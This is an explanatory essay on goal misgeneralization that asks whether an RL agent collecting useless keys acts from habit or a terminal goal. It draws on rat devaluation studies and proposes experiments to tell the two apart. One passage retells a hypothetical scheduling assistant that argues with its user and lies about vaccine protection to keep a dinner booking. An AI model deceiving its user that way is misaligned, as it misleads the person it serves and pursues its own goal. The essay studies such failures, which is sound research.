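# Habit or Terminal Goal: What Better Planning Reveals About an Agent That Pursues Useless Means

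## An agent that keeps collecting keys it cannot use

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward whenever it does what its designers want. Over many attempts, the agent learns to act in ways that earn more reward. It learns to pursue things that lead to reward, and sometimes it keeps pursuing them in places where they lead to nothing. This may be a habit, or training may have given the agent a new goal, so that it now pursues the old means for its own sake. Watching the agent once will rarely show which explanation is right, but it seems that a habit should weaken as the agent gets better at planning, while a goal should persist.

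### Keys and Chests

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a small maze game for studying such cases. He guessed that an agent trained where keys are scarce would learn the simple aim of gathering keys, since it would run into chests on the way to the next key anyway. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by adapting Heist, a game from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with software-generated levels.

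The maze holds keys and chests. When the agent walks over a key, the key goes into its inventory. If the agent has at least one key when it reaches a chest, the chest opens and one key disappears. The agent earns reward for each chest it opens, but none for collecting keys.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Every key there can open a chest, so collecting keys as fast as possible is close to the best strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys could never open anything. The rules and the reward stayed the same. The agent had seen no mazes like these in training, which by the paper's default settings covered 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps.

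In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The game displays the inventory as a row of keys in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those keys, with chests still unopened. Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

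They plot average reward, which was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but they don't report how many surplus keys the agent collected or how many steps it wasted on them. Barnett had suggested a more precise measure, which was to write one agent by hand that collects keys optimally and another that opens chests optimally, and see which of them the trained agent resembles.

Langosco and colleagues discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so opening a chest 100 steps later still earns about 90% of the discounted reward for opening it now. Unless the episode runs out, even a good planner therefore has only a mild reason to avoid a detour to fetch a useless key.

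Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give better numbers in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which reconstructs the game on a 13-by-13 grid. The ordinary training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests. They tracked how many keys the agent carried, since an agent carrying more than three keys in a test maze is probably collecting more than it needs. They also mixed key-rich mazes into training, in proportions from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With the standard method, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture, the failure persisted until about 10% of the training mazes were key-rich.

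A theorem in the same paper explains why a sprinkling of key-rich mazes can fail to help. Suppose reward in each maze runs from 0 to 1, and the agent does perfectly in ordinary mazes and terribly in the key-rich ones. If key-rich mazes make up 1% of training, the agent loses at most 0.01 of average reward. Any training process that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore stop at an agent that overcollects keys. (The theorem establishes only that this can happen. Whether it does happen depends on what the network finds easy to learn.)

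Agents can also keep collecting things other than keys after they stop being useful. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters. The agent could also collect shields, which destroy a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Language models show a milder version of this behaviour. In the maze experiments of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model picked up a key in 17% of runs even though the maze had no door.

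### Two readings of the surplus keys

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its competence but applies it to a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The term doesn't settle whether the agent is acting from habit or pursuing a terminal goal. Shah and colleagues, whose definition covers learning systems of any kind, state that the model need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one. Its behaviour only has to look like a good solution to some task other than the intended one.

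Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares the probability that a path through an environment was produced by an agent pursuing some reward with the probability that it was produced by a "device", meaning a fixed rule from observations to actions. On artificial paths in a plain grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent produced the paths that led efficiently to the wrong place, and 0.0674 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The test therefore separates competent from random movement quite well. But the devices were very simple rules that could observe only the type of cell directly in front of them, so a rich, well-trained habit of walking the shortest way to the nearest key would also be classified as an agent.

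So both readings remain possible. On the habit reading, reward followed walking to a visible key so regularly in training that the tendency became fixed, and the agent now does this in any maze with a key in view, without working out what the eighth key is for. On the terminal-goal reading, training left the agent with a standard by which having keys is good, and it fetches the eighth key for the same reason as the first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write down what such a standard could look like, a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η lies between 0 and 1. With η at 0.2, a key counts four times as much as a chest. They never trained an agent on this reward, but use it to describe what an agent trained on chests alone may end up acting as if it valued.

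Training on more mazes with many keys stops the agent from collecting keys it cannot use, but this doesn't show whether the behavior was a habit or a terminal goal, because more training can weaken a habit or change a goal.

Which explanation is right matters once somebody builds a stronger agent. If the agent collects surplus keys out of habit, better planning is at least a partial remedy, because an agent that looks far enough ahead can see that the key will open nothing. If keys have become an end in themselves, better planning will help the agent find shorter routes to them and get keys that used to be out of reach.

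Shah and colleagues illustrate the worse case with a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurants for a user before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call instead. The assistant knows what she prefers, yet it argues with her and finally tells her falsely that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease, so that the dinner goes ahead. A mere habit of booking tables would produce a wrong booking, but it is hard to see how it would produce the lie.

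### The terms, applied to keys

A *terminal goal* is an outcome that an agent treats as good in itself when it evaluates plans. For example, an agent might compare two plans for a maze with three chests. Both plans open all three chests at the same moments, but one also leaves the agent with seven spare keys. If keys are a terminal goal for the agent, it ranks that plan higher.

An *instrumental goal* is an outcome that an agent pursues because it expects that outcome to lead to something else it values. An agent for which keys are purely instrumental is indifferent between those two plans, and rejects the one with the spare keys if it takes even one step longer. Under the reward the designers used, keys have only instrumental value, but that can still justify collecting some early. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, a short detour for several keys may be worthwhile if it slightly delays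 opening the next chest but lets the agent open later ones faster.

A *habit* is a tendency to act, or to value an option, that the agent stored from past experience and does not recompute from present consequences. In the simplest kind, an *action habit*, seeing a key directly triggers a step towards it. A habit can also work through a *cached value*, a stored estimate of how good a state or action is, learned from past returns. The state "key nearby" might have a high cached value because, in training, a chest usually opened soon afterwards.

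Cached values and terminal goals are easy to confuse because both can be described as "the agent thinks keys are good". A cached value for keys is an estimate of future reward from chests. That estimate is wrong in a key-rich maze, and better information about the maze could correct it. A terminal goal for keys isn't an estimate of anything, so it contains no error about the maze for the agent to find.

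A single system can also store actions that don't match its stored values. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how promising each situation was and guided the actor's training. In CoinRun, a running and jumping game, the coin always lay against a wall at the right-hand end of the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials, even though the critic's estimate in a typical run peaked just before the wall, so the actor was not following the critic's values. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with the keys, so nobody can say which kind of habit collecting surplus keys would be, if it is a habit.

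*Planning depth* is the number of future steps an agent simulates before it relies on stored estimates of value. Suppose an agent is next to a spare key. If it simulates two steps, it predicts that the key will be in its inventory, then relies on its stored estimate of the value of carrying one. If it simulates as far as the last chest, it predicts that the key will still be unused.

Langosco and colleagues' agent had no planner of this sort. It was a feedforward neural network that chose each move from the current screen, with no memory of earlier screens. The network might have learned some internal search, but Langosco and colleagues do not claim that it did. The experiment shows what an agent without explicit planning does with surplus keys, but not how planning would change that behavior.

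*Capability*, finally, is how well a system achieves outcomes across tasks. It is separate from reward, so an agent that collects ten keys by the shortest possible route is very capable even though it may earn almost no reward. Shah and colleagues use a narrower provisional test, under which a model is capable of a task if a little tuning is enough to make it do the task well. By that test, an agent can be capable of opening chests even while it is collecting keys instead.

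### Three ways to raise capability

Predictions about "a more capable agent" are ambiguous unless we specify how the agent became more capable. The most important detail is whether its *weights* stay the same, because these numbers, which training adjusts, store any habit or goal the agent has learned.

Scaling up means using a larger network, more training data or more training computation. It always requires new training, which produces different weights. If a larger key-collecting agent leaves surplus keys alone, it may be planning better, or it may never have learned the tendency to collect them. Shah and colleagues hoped to see research on how goal misgeneralization changes with scale. Such research would be useful for forecasting, but on its own it could not show why the behaviour changed.

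Inference-time reasoning is computation that a trained model spends on a problem before it acts, with its weights unchanged. For a maze agent, this could be a search program that simulates more moves before each step. For a language model, it is usually a longer series of intermediate steps before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes part of the past year's gains to this technique. However, models that reason at length have mostly learned to do so in an extra round of training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains, and that training changes the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with its predecessor therefore mixes the effect of more reasoning with the effect of more training. Testing the same model with a small and then a large amount of reasoning separates the two.

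Giving an agent a tool may or may not involve changing its weights. Suppose the key agent gets a route finder, or a counter that displays how many chests are left. If it can already use the tool, its weights stay the same, but developers often train the model to use it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements of this sort, including fine-tuning a system to use a web browser. Fine-tuning is a short further round of training that changes the weights, typically for under 1% of the original training cost. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

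Tools can also open up new routes, which extra thinking cannot do. A route finder helps the agent foresee consequences, but a wall cutter creates routes that did not exist before. With the wall cutter, one can look for substitution of means, where an agent reaches the same outcome by a new route once the usual one is blocked or harder to use.

As an agent's planning improves, does it stop collecting keys it cannot use, continue unchanged, or continue by new means? An experimenter could test this by putting one trained agent, with its weights fixed, in mazes with ten keys and three chests, and counting the keys it goes out of its way to collect beyond those it can use. Keys that lie on its path to a chest would not count. The experimenter would then let the agent plan further ahead and, in some mazes, block its usual way to the keys.

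## Habits, and why deeper planning should weaken them

Psychologists have run a version of this test on animals, called *outcome devaluation*, since the early 1980s. They teach a rat to work for food, make the food repulsive, and then see whether the rat still works for it. If the rat keeps working as before, they usually conclude that it was acting out of habit.

### Rats that press for food they no longer want

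In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then made the rats averse to the pellets by pairing eating them with illness, before giving the rats access to the lever again.

No pellets arrive during the final stage of such a test, because a rat that pressed the lever and tasted one could learn by trial and error to stop. Without pellets, the rat can cut back only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. The rats did press less, so their pressing must have depended on what they expected to get from it.

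More practice changes the result. In 1982, Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500 before devaluing the pellets. The rats with 100 then pressed less, but those with 500 pressed just as much whether or not the pellets now repelled them.

Two old theories of learning each explain half of this. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, so that the sight of the lever comes to trigger pressing. Edward Tolman held that the animal learns which outcome an action produces. As Drummond and Niv (2024) explain, Tolman's account predicts that the animal should work less if it stops wanting the outcome or if the action stops producing it.

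The mazes with surplus keys make the second kind of change. Opening a chest is still worth as much, but an eighth key no longer leads to an open chest. The closest equivalent for a rat would be a lever that has stopped delivering pellets the rat still likes. An agent acting from habit should be slow to respond to either change.

Extensive training doesn't always produce a habit. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, reviewed the experiments and found two exceptions. When rats could press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, their actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after long training. The last action before the food, poking into the tray where it arrives, also seems to stay sensitive. The evidence for this is weaker because, in the experiment they cite, the effect was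 significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

Brain damage can also change whether rats respond to devaluation. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, keep responding to it no matter how long they train. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the frontal lobe, ignore it after only moderate training. Rats therefore seem to have two mechanisms for choosing actions, either of which can take over when the other is damaged.

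One weakness of the test is that a rat can fail it without having a habit. It may be confused, it may have forgotten what the lever does, or it may know everything it needs and still fail to draw the right conclusion. Similarly, a program that fetches useless keys may just be planning badly. Better planning would fix that too, so if the program stops fetching useless keys when it plans better, that doesn't prove it had a habit.

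### Two accounts of what a habit stores

On one account, a habit is a cached value. A common way to learn cached values, called Q-learning, adjusts them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) is the stored value of taking action a in situation s, r is the reward received, and s′ is the next situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the stored value. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the stored value and the value the agent now has reason to expect.

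Suppose a chest pays 1, α is 0.5, and the agent starts with all its values at 0. The value of opening a chest with a key in hand rises to 0.5 the first time the agent does it and to 0.75 the second time. From then on, picking up a key also gains value, even though it pays nothing itself, because it leads to a situation with a high stored value. With enough repetition, value spreads backwards from the chest to the key and then to the corridor that leads to the key.

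The result is quick to use, because the agent only has to look up a number. But the number doesn't record where it came from, so a stored 0.8 for "pick up the key" stays at 0.8 when the chests run out. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem. When a route closes or a place changes in value, an agent with a model of its environment usually has to change only the matching part of the model, while an agent with cached values has to relearn the value of every step that leads to the change. Daw and colleagues explain the rats' persistence in this way. The cached value of pressing the lever isn't tied to a particular food, so it stays the same after the food is devalued, until the rat presses again and gets a bad pellet.

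On the other account, a habit has no value in it. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a model in which the agent strengthens an action by taking it, whether or not reward follows. The model still reproduces the main findings about habits, including insensitivity to devaluation and to a broken link between action and outcome. It also accounts for the tendency of people and animals in many choice experiments to repeat their last choice more often than its results would justify.

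In this model, rewards still affect habits, but only indirectly. A goal-directed system chooses an action because it brings reward, the agent repeats it, and repetition turns it into a habit. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, show this in a simulation with two actions. Action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, and after 1,000 trials they swap. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is now better. The habit keeps favouring A until long after the swap, and shifts towards B only once the agent has been choosing B consistently.

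Cached values and action habits both count as habits here, because the agent recomputes neither from present consequences. Miller and colleagues instead group cached values with planning in one value-based system and keep the word "habit" for the tendency to repeat an action. Some evidence from the brain supports their grouping. Signals of cached value and planning appear in largely the same regions, and damage to those regions mostly disrupts goal-directed behaviour, while habits depend on other circuits.

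There is also evidence of value-free repetition in people. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) found that people had a bias towards repeated actions that did not depend directly on past rewards, and that goal-directed control had less influence as they repeated their actions.

Outcome devaluation cannot distinguish the two accounts, because a rat with a cached value and a rat with an action habit would both keep pressing the lever. The two rats would respond differently to better planning, and their responses depend on how planning and habit combine.

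### Giving control to the more reliable estimate

An agent that can both plan and consult a cache will sometimes get two different answers. Daw and colleagues propose that it should follow the more reliable one. In their model, the planner and the cache each estimate the value of every action, along with a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is, and the agent uses the estimate with the smaller variance.

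Variance here measures the agent's uncertainty about the odds, not the randomness of each outcome. If the agent knows that a lever has exactly a 50% chance of giving a reward, its estimate has no variance, even though the result of each press is random.

At the start of training the planner has the smaller variance, because it makes better use of limited experience. Once it learns that pressing the lever delivers food, it can immediately use this to evaluate every sequence of actions that includes the lever, whereas in the cache value spreads backwards only one step at a time. But planning takes calculation, which an agent with limited time and memory has to approximate. Daw and colleagues represent the resulting error as noise that builds up with each step of search. Looking up a cached value adds almost no noise, so after enough training the cache becomes more reliable than the planner,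 at least for actions several steps away from the reward.

Their simulations reproduce the pattern in the rats. With one lever and one food, the planner controls the lever press early in training and the cache takes over later. The planner keeps control of poking into the food tray, because this action is only one step from the food and needs less search. With two actions and two foods, the agent gets less experience with each. This impairs the cache more than the planner, so the planner keeps control of the lever press as well.

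An older theory explains differently why habits take over. In the version that *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) describes, the link from situation to response grows stronger with training until it outweighs the animal's knowledge of what its action produces. Accuracy plays no direct part. If Daw and colleagues are right, an animal that became better at planning should rely on planning again, but on the older theory it might not.

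Even under the theory of Daw and colleagues, searching further ahead does not always weaken a habit. Suppose the cached value of a key has a variance of 0.02, and each step of search adds 0.002 to the variance of the plan. After more than ten steps, the plan is less certain than the cached value, so the agent acts on the cached value. A key-collecting agent with a poor model of its maze could therefore search a hundred steps ahead, correctly conclude that the key is useless, and still collect it because the plan has the higher variance. Planning has to become more accurate as well as deeper to weaken a habit. This is fairly easy for a program with an exact copy of the game's rules, because the variance added per step can be close to zero.

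### Planning for a few steps and then relying on habit

Daw and colleagues mostly treat the planner and the cache as rivals, but they mention that reinforcement learning programs often search part of the way and then use cached values for the rest. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people do the same. They call the strategy "plan-until-habit". An agent that simulates k steps gives an action the value

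Q = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k Q_habit(s_k, a_k)

The terms up to r_(k−1) are the rewards the agent foresees in its simulation, each discounted by how far off it is. The last term is the cached value at the point where the simulation stops. When k is 0, the agent doesn't simulate and acts only on the cache. As k grows without limit, the cached term disappears and the agent relies only on planning. If chance affects what happens next, the agent averages over the possible next situations. It assumes that it will take the best option at each future choice.

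Keramati and colleagues designed a three-stage game to test whether people plan this way. At the first stage, the player chooses between two pictures. Each picture leads to one of two second-stage situations with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3. The player then chooses between two more pictures, which lead in the same uncertain way to one of four end points. Only one end point holds a reward at any time. The reward stays there for about five rounds on average, then moves at random to one of the other three.

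Thirty university students in London, aged 20 to 30, played for between £7 and £30, depending on how many points they collected. Half, chosen at random, had 2 seconds to respond at each stage, and the other half had 700 milliseconds. The game is too short for anyone to plan more than two steps, so k can be 0, 1 or 2.

A player's next first-stage choice gives away how far they planned. Suppose a player has just found a reward. A player who plans both steps works out which first choice is most likely to lead back to the same end point. A player who plans one step aims for the same second-stage situation and ignores what happened after it. A player who relies on the cache alone repeats whatever choice came before the reward. The three strategies therefore predict different choices:

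| Transitions in the rewarded round | Plans two steps | Plans one step, then uses the cache | Uses the cache only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

In the bottom row, the full planner repeats its first choice because the two rare transitions cancel out. They took it to an end point that its first choice usually leads towards anyway.

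The group with 2 seconds showed clear signs of full planning after both rewarded and unrewarded rounds (P < 0.001 for each). Its signs of one-step planning were weaker, and were significant after unrewarded rounds (P < 0.002) but not after rewarded ones (P = 0.073). The group with 700 milliseconds showed significant signs of both strategies after both kinds of round.

Keramati and colleagues found that players with more time used full planning more, both after rewarded rounds (P = 0.011) and after unrewarded ones (P = 0.027). Players under time pressure relied more on one-step planning after rewarded rounds (P = 0.034), but the groups did not differ in this after unrewarded rounds (P = 0.9).

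The researchers also fitted models in which players mix the strategies in different proportions. For first-stage choices, the best model for both groups mixed full planning with one-step planning and included no pure habit. The weight on one-step planning was larger under time pressure (P < 0.01). At the second stage only one step remains, so a player can either plan it or use the cache. The weight on habit at this stage was 0.37 ± 0.18 for the group with 2 seconds and 0.59 ± 0.23 for the group with 700 milliseconds. Players who relied on the cache at one stage also tended to rely on it at the other.

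Cached values explain why these players preferred one picture to the other. Stopping after one step of planning cannot explain it, because no reward is available at the first stage. A player who looked one step ahead and gave the later steps no estimated value would have valued both pictures at zero and had no reason to prefer either.

The experiment is good evidence that people combine planning with cached values, and somewhat weaker evidence that time pressure changes how much they rely on each. The groups were small, and one of the four direct comparisons showed no difference. The players with 700 milliseconds also had more practice, completing 500 rounds while the others completed 350. Long practice encourages habits in rats, so the extra 150 rounds could explain some of the difference in habit weights. Keramati and colleagues tested only time pressure, but they expect that stress and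 a heavy load on working memory would also make people plan less deeply.

### A useless key, step by step

The plan-until-habit formula gives an exact prediction for the agent that collects keys. Suppose the agent can take a detour to pick up a key that will never open anything. It has a cached value of 0.8 for carrying a spare key, left over from training, and the detour brings an immediate penalty of 0.2. The detour changes nothing else, so the agent opens the same chests at the same times either way.

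When the agent simulates the detour, it foresees the cost of 0.2 and then no reward from the key, however far it looks. At the end of the simulation it is still carrying the spare key, so it adds the cached value, discounted by k steps. The detour therefore looks better than skipping the key by

γ^k × 0.8 − 0.2

and the agent stops making the detour once γ^k × 0.8 falls below 0.2. The table shows what is left of the cached value at different planning depths.

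| Steps simulated (k) | Cached value after discounting, γ = 0.9 | Cached value after discounting, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.472 | 0.761 |
| 13 | 0.203 | 0.702 |
| 14 | 0.183 | 0.695 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.484 |
| 137 | below 0.001 | 0.2019 |
| 138 | below 0.001 | 0.1999 |

The agent gives up the detour when it simulates 14 steps if γ is 0.9, and 138 steps if γ is 0.99. At 0.999, the value Langosco and colleagues used, it would have to simulate 1,386. If the agent doesn't discount at all, the cached value never shrinks, and looking further ahead makes no difference as long as the simulation stops before the game ends.

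Planning further ahead lowers the value of the useless key but not that of a useful one, so discounting alone doesn't explain why the agent gives up the useless key. Suppose a useful key will open a chest worth 1 in ten steps, and γ is 0.9. The key's correct value now is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If the agent simulates five steps, the chest is then five steps away, so the correct cached value at that point is about 0.59. Discounting this by five steps gives 0.35 again. If the agent simulates all ten steps, it finds the chest itself, and the answer is still 0.35. With the useless key, no chest gets closer and the cached value stays at 0.8 wherever the simulation stops, so discounting it over more steps gives a lower value.

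The end of the episode has a stronger effect. No reward can arrive after it, so an agent that simulates to the end doesn't need a cached value. The 0.8 drops out of the formula, and only the penalty of 0.2 remains. If 60 steps are left, an agent that simulates all 60 will skip the useless key at any discount factor, including 0.99, where it would otherwise have to simulate 138.

The constant 0.8 is a simplification. A trained network estimates value from everything on the screen, and its estimate might drop sharply as soon as the last chest is gone. The agent would then skip the key once it could simulate as far as the last chest, which may happen at a much shallower depth than the table gives. The estimate could also rise along the way, and then the agent would need to look further. The agent's simulation also has to get the rules right. If it doesn't predict that the chests will run out,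 the agent may expect the spare key to open one, and simulating further won't correct the mistake.

Deeper planning doesn't erase the cached value either. If the agent's weights stay fixed, the 0.8 is still stored. So we can test two predictions about this kind of habit: the agent should make fewer detours as its planning depth increases, and it should go back to making them when the depth decreases.

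### Why an action habit does not follow this curve

An action habit has no cached value that discounting could shrink. Keramati and colleagues note that some forms of habit are more extreme than the cached values they studied. If seeing a key triggers a step towards it, the effect of deeper planning depends on whether the agent plans at all before taking that step.

In the model of Miller and colleagues, the agent scores each action by combining the value from its goal-directed system with the strength of its habit. If w is the weight on the goal-directed system, the score can take the form

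score = w × planned value + (1 − w) × habit strength

Suppose the same agent has no cached value for spare keys, only a habit of walking to them. Its planner correctly rates the detour 0.2 below skipping the key after simulating a single step, because the penalty is immediate and the detour has no later effects. Habit strength is 0.6 higher for the detour than for skipping. The agent therefore makes the detour whenever (1 − w) × 0.6 is greater than w × 0.2, that is, whenever w is below 0.75.

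This condition doesn't depend on the planning depth k. Planning 14 steps ahead gives the same result as planning 1,000 steps ahead, and at a weight of 0.5 the habit outweighs the planner in both cases. When w is 0, the agent never uses its planner when it sees a key, so improving the planner has no effect. The detours will stop only if w increases.

In Miller and colleagues' simulation, the goal-directed system gets less weight as the habit grows stronger. It regains weight after the swap, when the rewards that follow from goal-directed choices begin to differ from the agent's overall rate of reward. The habit therefore has less influence once following it means losing enough reward. A detour to collect a useless key may never have this effect, because it usually loses an agent like Langosco and colleagues' very little reward.

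Experiments on cues and rewards also suggest that it matters how much an agent loses by following a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews studies in which people or animals learn that a cue predicts a reward, and the cue later prompts them to do whatever used to earn that reward. Making the reward mildly less valuable, for example by letting them eat their fill, did not weaken the cue's effect, but strong and complete devaluation disrupted it substantially. Eder and Dignath favour a theory in which control over a habit depends on how much the agent gains by exercising that control. If they are right, an agent might fetch useless keys when the detour is short and stop to think when it is long, even though its planning ability is the same in both cases.

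This makes it hard to interpret a result in which deeper planning doesn't change the agent's behavior. Suppose an experimenter raises the agent's planning depth from 10 to 1,000 steps and it keeps fetching useless keys. The agent may have an action habit that bypasses the planner, in which case even a one-step planner would end the detours if it chose every move. If the agent is a program, the experimenter can test this by forcing it to plan every move. Even then, habit can influence the agent's behavior by determining which actions the planner considers or which goal it plans for.

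## Terminal goals, and why they should survive the loss of a means

An agent that simulates several plans still has to decide which is best. In the plan-until-habit formula, a terminal goal belongs with the rewards the agent foresees rather than with the cached value at the end. It is part of the standard the agent uses to score what happens in a plan.

Keys are therefore a terminal goal for an agent if they count in their own right when it scores plans, regardless of how they came to count or how much. If an agent's standard treats a key as worth a hundredth of a chest, keys are a terminal goal for it, though it will rarely go out of its way for one. The standard doesn't have to be written down anywhere in the agent. The agent only has to rank plans as though keys earned credit, in a way that can't be explained by what it expects the keys to lead to.

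### A key worth 0.8 in itself

The earlier detour to a useless key had a penalty of 0.2. This time, the 0.8 is what the agent's own standard awards for picking up a key. The agent foresees both the penalty and the award on the first step it simulates, so the detour beats skipping the key by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The detour has no later effects, so looking further ahead doesn't change that advantage.

The table shows how much better the detour looks than skipping the key when γ is 0.9.

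| Steps simulated | 0.8 is a cached value | 0.8 is in the agent's standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.272 | 0.600 |
| 14 | −0.017 | 0.600 |
| 50 | −0.196 | 0.600 |
| To the end of the episode | −0.200 | 0.600 |

Deeper planning can even make the agent collect more useless keys. If the key is ten steps away, the award is worth 0.8 × 0.9^10 now, or about 0.28, which still exceeds the penalty of 0.2. An agent that simulates ten steps will find this out and set off for the key, while one that simulates five and has no cached value for getting closer to a key will stay where it is.

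The detour's score stays at 0.6 only if the agent loses nothing but the penalty by taking it. If fetching the key made the agent miss a chest worth 1 after discounting, the detour would score 0.8 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. An agent that planned far enough to see this would skip the key, even though keys would still be one of its terminal goals. To test for a terminal goal, an experimenter therefore needs detours that don't make the agent give up anything else it values much.

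### Romeo and the iron filings

If better planning doesn't change an agent's goal, it should change how the agent reaches that goal. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1918, first published in 1890), compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going around it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another route.

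James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog at the bottom of a pail of water. Both rise, but if an upside-down jar full of water is above them, the bubbles lodge under the glass, while the frog explores until it finds its way down and around the rim. James took pursuing future ends and choosing the means to them as the mark of a mind.

This is substitution of means, and an experimenter can easily set it up for the agent that collects keys. The experimenter walls off the corridor the agent has always used and adds a bench that makes a key when the agent steps onto it, at the same penalty of 0.2. The agent can predict what the bench does but has never practised using it.

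An agent with only a habit of walking towards visible keys has no reason to approach the bench, because it sees no key there. It may walk up to the new wall and stay there. If keys are a terminal goal, the agent simulates stepping onto the bench, finds a key in its simulated inventory, and scores the plan at 0.6.

It matters that the bench is new, because an agent could store two habits in training and fall back on one when the other fails. Using a route it has never practised largely rules this out. The same problem arises in an experiment James describes, in which acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog. The frog wipes the acid off with its right foot, and if that foot has been amputated, it often uses the left one instead. A reserve reflex that fires when the irritation continues would produce these movements, though some physiologists took them as evidence that the frog's spinal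 cord acts for a purpose. James himself says that a frog's defensive movements can be almost as regular as a jumping-jack's.

A cached value can also lead an agent to the bench. If an agent stored the 0.8 for carrying a key, however it got the key, and it simulates five steps, it adds 0.472 to any plan that ends with a key in hand. That is more than the penalty, so it uses the bench. If it simulates 14 steps, it doesn't use the bench. A single trip to the bench is good evidence that the agent planned, but it doesn't show what the agent was planning for.

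### An agent that needs keys also finds new routes

The main objection to this test is that an agent with a purely instrumental goal would also pass it. An agent that has no key and still has a chest to unlock will go to the bench whether or not it values keys for their own sake. Similarly, Romeo would climb the wall to reach Juliet even if he only wanted to borrow money from her. Testing whether an agent substitutes one means for another can distinguish planning from action habits, but not terminal goals from instrumental ones.

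To do that, the experimenter also has to vary whether the key is useful. This gives four kinds of maze, in which the key is useful or useless and the usual route is open or blocked. The table gives the prediction for each.

| Maze | Action habit | Cached value for carrying a key | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key useful, route open | Collects the key | Collects the key | Collects the key | Collects the key |
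| Key useful, route blocked | Ignores the bench | Uses the bench | Uses the bench | Uses the bench |
| Key useless, route open | Collects the key | Collects it only if planning is shallow | Leaves the key | Collects the key |
| Key useless, route blocked | Ignores the bench | Uses the bench only if planning is shallow | Ignores the bench | Uses the bench |

The most informative maze has a useless key and a blocked route. An agent that plans deeply, knows the key is useless and still goes to the bench is behaving as if keys were a terminal goal. If it ignores the bench both there and in the maze with a useful key and a blocked route, it may not know how to use the bench.

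The experimenter can also raise the penalty for using the bench until the agent refuses to use it. In the earlier example of a useful key, the chest is ten steps away and worth about 0.35 now. An agent with only an instrumental goal will accept a penalty of up to 0.35 for a useful key and none for a useless one. If the agent also values keys at 0.8 in themselves, the limits are 1.15 and 0.8. Making the key useful raises the limit by 0.35 in both cases, so the size of that increase doesn't show whether the agent has a terminal goal. The experimenter has to measure the limit for a useless key.

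A key counts as useless here only if it serves nothing else the agent values and the agent knows this. An agent that thinks another chest may appear, or that it can carry keys into the next maze, has an instrumental reason to make a spare key. Removing every chest may not be enough if the agent has often seen chests arrive late. The experimenter would have to check what the agent expects, for example by seeing whether it also stocks up on other things that would be useful only if a new chest appeared.

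### Rewards that count means as ends

In Keys and Chests, the designers rewarded the agent only for opening chests, so any terminal goal for keys would have had to develop in training. A means can become an end more directly if the reward function includes a reward for the means itself. This can happen when developers train a model to infer the reward function from people's choices instead of writing it by hand.

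*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, AAAI 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. If she likes them, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. The assistant can't tell which to do from her choice alone.

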